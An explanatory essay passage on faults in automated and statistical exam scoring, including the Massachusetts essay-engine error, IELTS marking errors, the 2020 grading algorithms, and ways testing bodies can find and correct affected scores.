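For the fault to be noticed, a person who reads one of these essays has to score it differently from the engine, which is more likely if they cannot see the engine's score. Someone then has to pick out that disagreement from the ordinary ones. If the sample contains 70,000 essays and the human and engine scores differ on 30 percent of them, there are 21,000 disagreements, and the essays affected by the fault account for less than 1 percent of these. A supervisor who sorts the disagreements by size would quickly find a gap of six points, but gaps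 of one or two points would look normal.

Someone also has to compare the suspicious essays, because a scorer who sees only one has no reason to suspect a pattern. Finally, whoever spots the pattern needs the authority to hold back results and order a search for other affected essays. A programme that only replaces the engine's scores with human ones would correct the scores of the 140 essays in the sample and leave the other 1,260 wrong.

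Neither DESE nor Cognia appears to have explained publicly where this process failed, what the technical issue was, how long it lasted, which grades it affected or how many scores were too high. Nor does either appear to have said whether the human scorers read any of the affected essays. If the fault occurred after the scorers had drawn their sample, they may have read none.

DESE said that, besides the rescoring, the score distributions of randomly selected batches of essays were reviewed again. This check would be a weak way to find more wrong scores unless the fault was concentrated in a few batches. At the overall error rate, a batch of 1,000 essays would contain about two wrong scores, too few to noticeably change its distribution.

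### Faults without an AI engine

A much larger fault affected IELTS, an English test that many people take for visas and university admission. Software marks the typed answers in its listening and reading parts against lists of accepted answers. Ofqual noted that human experts had set up this system and that it used no machine learning.

*Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* (Camden, 2026) describes two separate problems. Answer keys ended up in the wrong order when data passed between the testing and marking systems. The software also sometimes gave no marks for a correct answer with an accent or umlaut, although IELTS policy was to ignore these symbols. According to *Cambridge English fined £875k for incorrect results due to marking errors* (Burns, 2026), the errors began in August 2023, and the testing body discovered them only in September 2025, during a system update.

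During those two years, IELTS processed 7,786,614 tests, of which 93,865 contained marking errors. The corrections changed a result in 63,216 tests, taken by 62,794 people. According to IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026), 20,602 overall scores rose and 1,115 fell, nearly all by half a point on the nine-point scale. The errors lowered the average overall score across all tests by only about 0.001 points, so nobody could have found them by watching the average.

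Individual appeals are a poor way to find such a fault because candidates may trust the system too much to use them. Tuoi Tre News' *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test takers in Vietnam* describes a candidate who doubted his reading score of 7.0, which was much lower than expected, but thought the scoring system could not be wrong. The corrected score was 8.5.

Four of the errors affected whether someone qualified for a visa, and all four people later retook the test and met the requirement. Ofqual found no evidence of wider material harm from other organisations' use of the wrong results, but acknowledged that the data were limited. Such harm is hard to trace because a candidate who fell half a point short of a university's requirement might never have applied, and the university would have no record of them.

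The 2026 Texas review of very short typed answers, which raised scores on 1.7 percent of the tests checked, also concerned simple software rules. A state spokesperson gave The Texas Tribune the example of accepting "ferst" where the right answer was "first". The state calls this a routine annual review, and accepting a misspelling arguably makes the policy more generous rather than repairing a fault. But the effect on students is similar, because a rule that leaves out an acceptable spelling denies credit to everyone who uses it.

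The state lowered no scores and updated school ratings without waiting for appeals. Five districts and nine schools received higher ratings. One middle school in Galveston rose six points, from 69, a D, to 75.

### When the correction process fails

A fault can also delay corrections. In June 2025, the school district of Arlington, Texas, asked the state to have people rescore 4,370 tests. In late July, the Texas Education Agency told the district that an issue on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of that year's school ratings. The district planned to appeal, saying that five schools had received lower ratings than they deserved, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

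Superintendent Matt Smith said the district had receipts showing it sent its requests on time. The Dallas Express quotes him blaming "an error on the back end" and saying that Dallas and other districts got their results earlier. The state does not appear to have explained the error publicly. Arlington had received some rescored results by early August, so the state had processed at least some of the requests, but too late for the ratings.

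The known fault was in the handling of rescoring requests, although news reports linked the dispute to AI scoring. The same fault would have caused the same delay if people had assigned every original score. Arlington reportedly spent more than $200,000, close to the $218,500 cost of 4,370 requests at $50 each before any refunds. An agency could reduce the harm by keeping a result provisional until it has answered every request that arrived on time.

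### Grades without exams in 2020

In 2020, the pandemic forced exam organisations to cancel exams, and several of them used statistical models to assign grades instead. The models estimated what students might have achieved, because there were no exam answers to score.

For A levels in England, teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model started from the grades the school's earlier students had received, adjusted them for differences in prior attainment, and distributed the resulting grades by rank. Suppose the adjusted figures allotted two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds to a class of 20. The student ranked third would get a B, even if they would have earned an A in the exam. In very small classes, students received the grades their teachers had proposed.

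The results came out on August 13 and were lower than the teachers' grades in nearly 40 percent of cases. Schools could appeal if an exam board had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure, and in some circumstances if earlier results were a poor guide to that year's class. Students could not challenge their teachers' grades or rankings on academic grounds. The government also promised appeals based on mock exams, but Ofqual withdrew the rules for these within hours of publishing them on August 15.

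Two days later, Ofqual abandoned the model's grades. Students received the grade their teachers had proposed, or the calculated grade if it was higher. This ended the dispute over the model but made results much more generous than in 2019. About 38 percent of grades in England were A or A*, up from about 25 percent.

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs an international school-leaving qualification, calculated grades for more than 170,000 students that summer. It combined coursework marks, teachers' predictions and data about each school's past results. Schools could have coursework marked again, but re-marking could not remove the influence of the school's past results.

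Norway's data protection authority told the IB in August that it intended to order a correction of the grades. It preliminarily found the grades unfair and inaccurate under the GDPR, because a school's past results did not reflect a student's own level. It also criticised a lack of transparency. The IB revised its method later that month, raising many grades and lowering none. The authority does not appear to have issued a final order.

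The accuracy argument is stronger here than in the Nowak case. Even a wrong exam answer accurately records what the candidate wrote, and an examiner can assess it, but a grade that depends partly on other students' results is not based on such an answer.

For the same reason, the events of 2020 are poor evidence about scoring engines. An examiner can reread an essay and show that its score is wrong, as Crocker-Roberge did. In 2020, nobody could show what a student would have achieved in an exam that never took place. The models also largely worked as designed, so people objected to the method rather than to a malfunction. Still, an appeal limited to wrong data and procedural errors cannot correct a fault in the method of either a grading model or a scoring engine.

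### Tools for correcting everyone

Some testing systems already have tools for correcting many scores together, but none of the cases above involved a complete set.

| Tool | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to challenge results before they become final | Massachusetts | Lasts four working days, and the listed problems do not include wrong essay scores |
| Duty to look for similar cases after an appeal | England | Applies only once the exam board recognises a failure in its process |
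| Notice to everyone affected | IELTS, after its 2023–2025 errors | Depends on the testing body finding every case |
| Public incident report | England, through Ofqual's notice about IELTS | Came nine months after the discovery |
| Outside scrutiny | Ofqual's investigations in England and expert approval of tests in Texas | Does not routinely check live scores for hidden faults |

A period for challenges works best when the fault is concentrated, because a principal can hardly miss a very low pass rate, while one or two odd essays in a district are easy to overlook. In 2005, Oregon's education department scored about 600 writing tests correctly but recorded the wrong pass results. The errors lowered pass rates at ten high schools, to 5 percent at one. Borja (2005), in *Oregon Education Agency Fixes Test-Result Errors*, reported that districts challenged the preliminary results and the department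 corrected them the next month.

Families, who know their children best, may also see scores too late. Massachusetts planned to open an online portal for families on August 14, 2026, four days after that year's reporting period ended, according to DESE's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026). At least some families seem to have had English results sooner, since SEBRSD, a Massachusetts school district, told parents that these were available and mathematics results would follow in August. To use the extra time, a parent still needs to see the essay and know where to report a doubtful score.

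A testing body can also check results before anyone complains. In 2004, Connecticut had the written answers of some 120,000 students rescored because the results did not match an earlier pilot of the same exams (Education Week, 2004). Districts normally received results in January, but the rescoring delayed them, possibly until spring. Such a delay is serious if students need the results for graduation, but less so if schools mainly use them for planning.

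### Searching after one appeal

England comes closest to requiring a search for other affected students. Under Ofqual's general conditions, an exam board that discovers a failure in its assessment process through an appeal must take all reasonable steps to identify other students affected by it. The board must also correct or reduce the effects and prevent a recurrence. Texas and Massachusetts appear to have no equivalent written duty, although Cognia did look for more cases after the report from Lowell.

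A testing body could search for other affected scores when a reviewer changes a score by more than half the available points, or when several successful appeals involve the same question or the same unusual feature. Searching after every successful appeal would be wasteful, because most changed scores reflect ordinary disagreement between scorers. The Lowell essay that went from 0 to 6 would have met the first condition, but the other two essays would not have.

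Automated scoring has an advantage at this stage. Once developers have repaired the engine, it can rescore all 750,000 essays and list every score that changes. If there are 3,000 changes and a careful reading takes six minutes, people can check them in 300 hours. Reading every essay again would take 75,000 hours. If a group of human scorers had misunderstood the rubric, other people would have to read everything the group had scored.

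The method requires the testing body to keep every answer, its original score and the exact version of the engine. It works less well for a language model that gives the same essay different scores on different runs. If random variation alone changed 2 percent of scores, the list would contain 15,000 essays that had nothing to do with the fault. The method also cannot find errors that the repaired engine repeats.

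### Telling people, and lowering scores

IELTS emailed everyone it had identified as affected, with updated results and information about refunds and new tests. Only 26,246 people, about 42 percent of the total, requested and received a refund. Some of the rest may have been satisfied with the correction, and others may have missed the email or not wanted the trouble of applying. Automatic refunds would have reached more people.

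In Massachusetts, DESE gave its public account after the television station NBC10 had reported the error. It is unclear whether all affected families received an explanation or only the corrected score. A family that sees only the final score cannot know that an earlier one may have influenced a school's decisions over the summer.

Lowering a score is harder to justify than raising one, because the student may already have relied on the original score. Texas lowered none in its 2026 review, while IELTS lowered 1,115 overall scores and invalidated the old certificates when it issued new ones. For a test that certifies a skill, it seems reasonable to correct the record for future use but let past admissions stand unless the error created a real danger. The rule might reasonably be stricter for a surgeon's licence than for a place on a history course.

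### Incident reports and audits

The IELTS case produced the fullest public account because an outside regulator oversees the test. Ofqual fined the University of Cambridge, whose exam body had made the errors, £875,000, or about £14 per affected person. The exam body also spent more than £6 million on refunds, compensation, support and other remedies. Ofqual's *Undertaking and notices of monetary penalty and costs recovery* (2026) includes an undertaking to prevent the errors from recurring.

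The EU's AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the rules that make scoring engines high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Even then, providers would report to the authorities, not to candidates. A wrong score might not count as a serious incident unless it involved a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Approval before a test begins cannot detect a fault that develops during scoring. To find out whether the usual checks would catch such a fault, an outside auditor could secretly change the scores of 200 essays with a common feature in a copy of the live data. The auditor could then see whether the checks found the pattern, how long they took and whether staff traced all 200 essays. Massachusetts could do this with its 10 percent sample without affecting any student's result.
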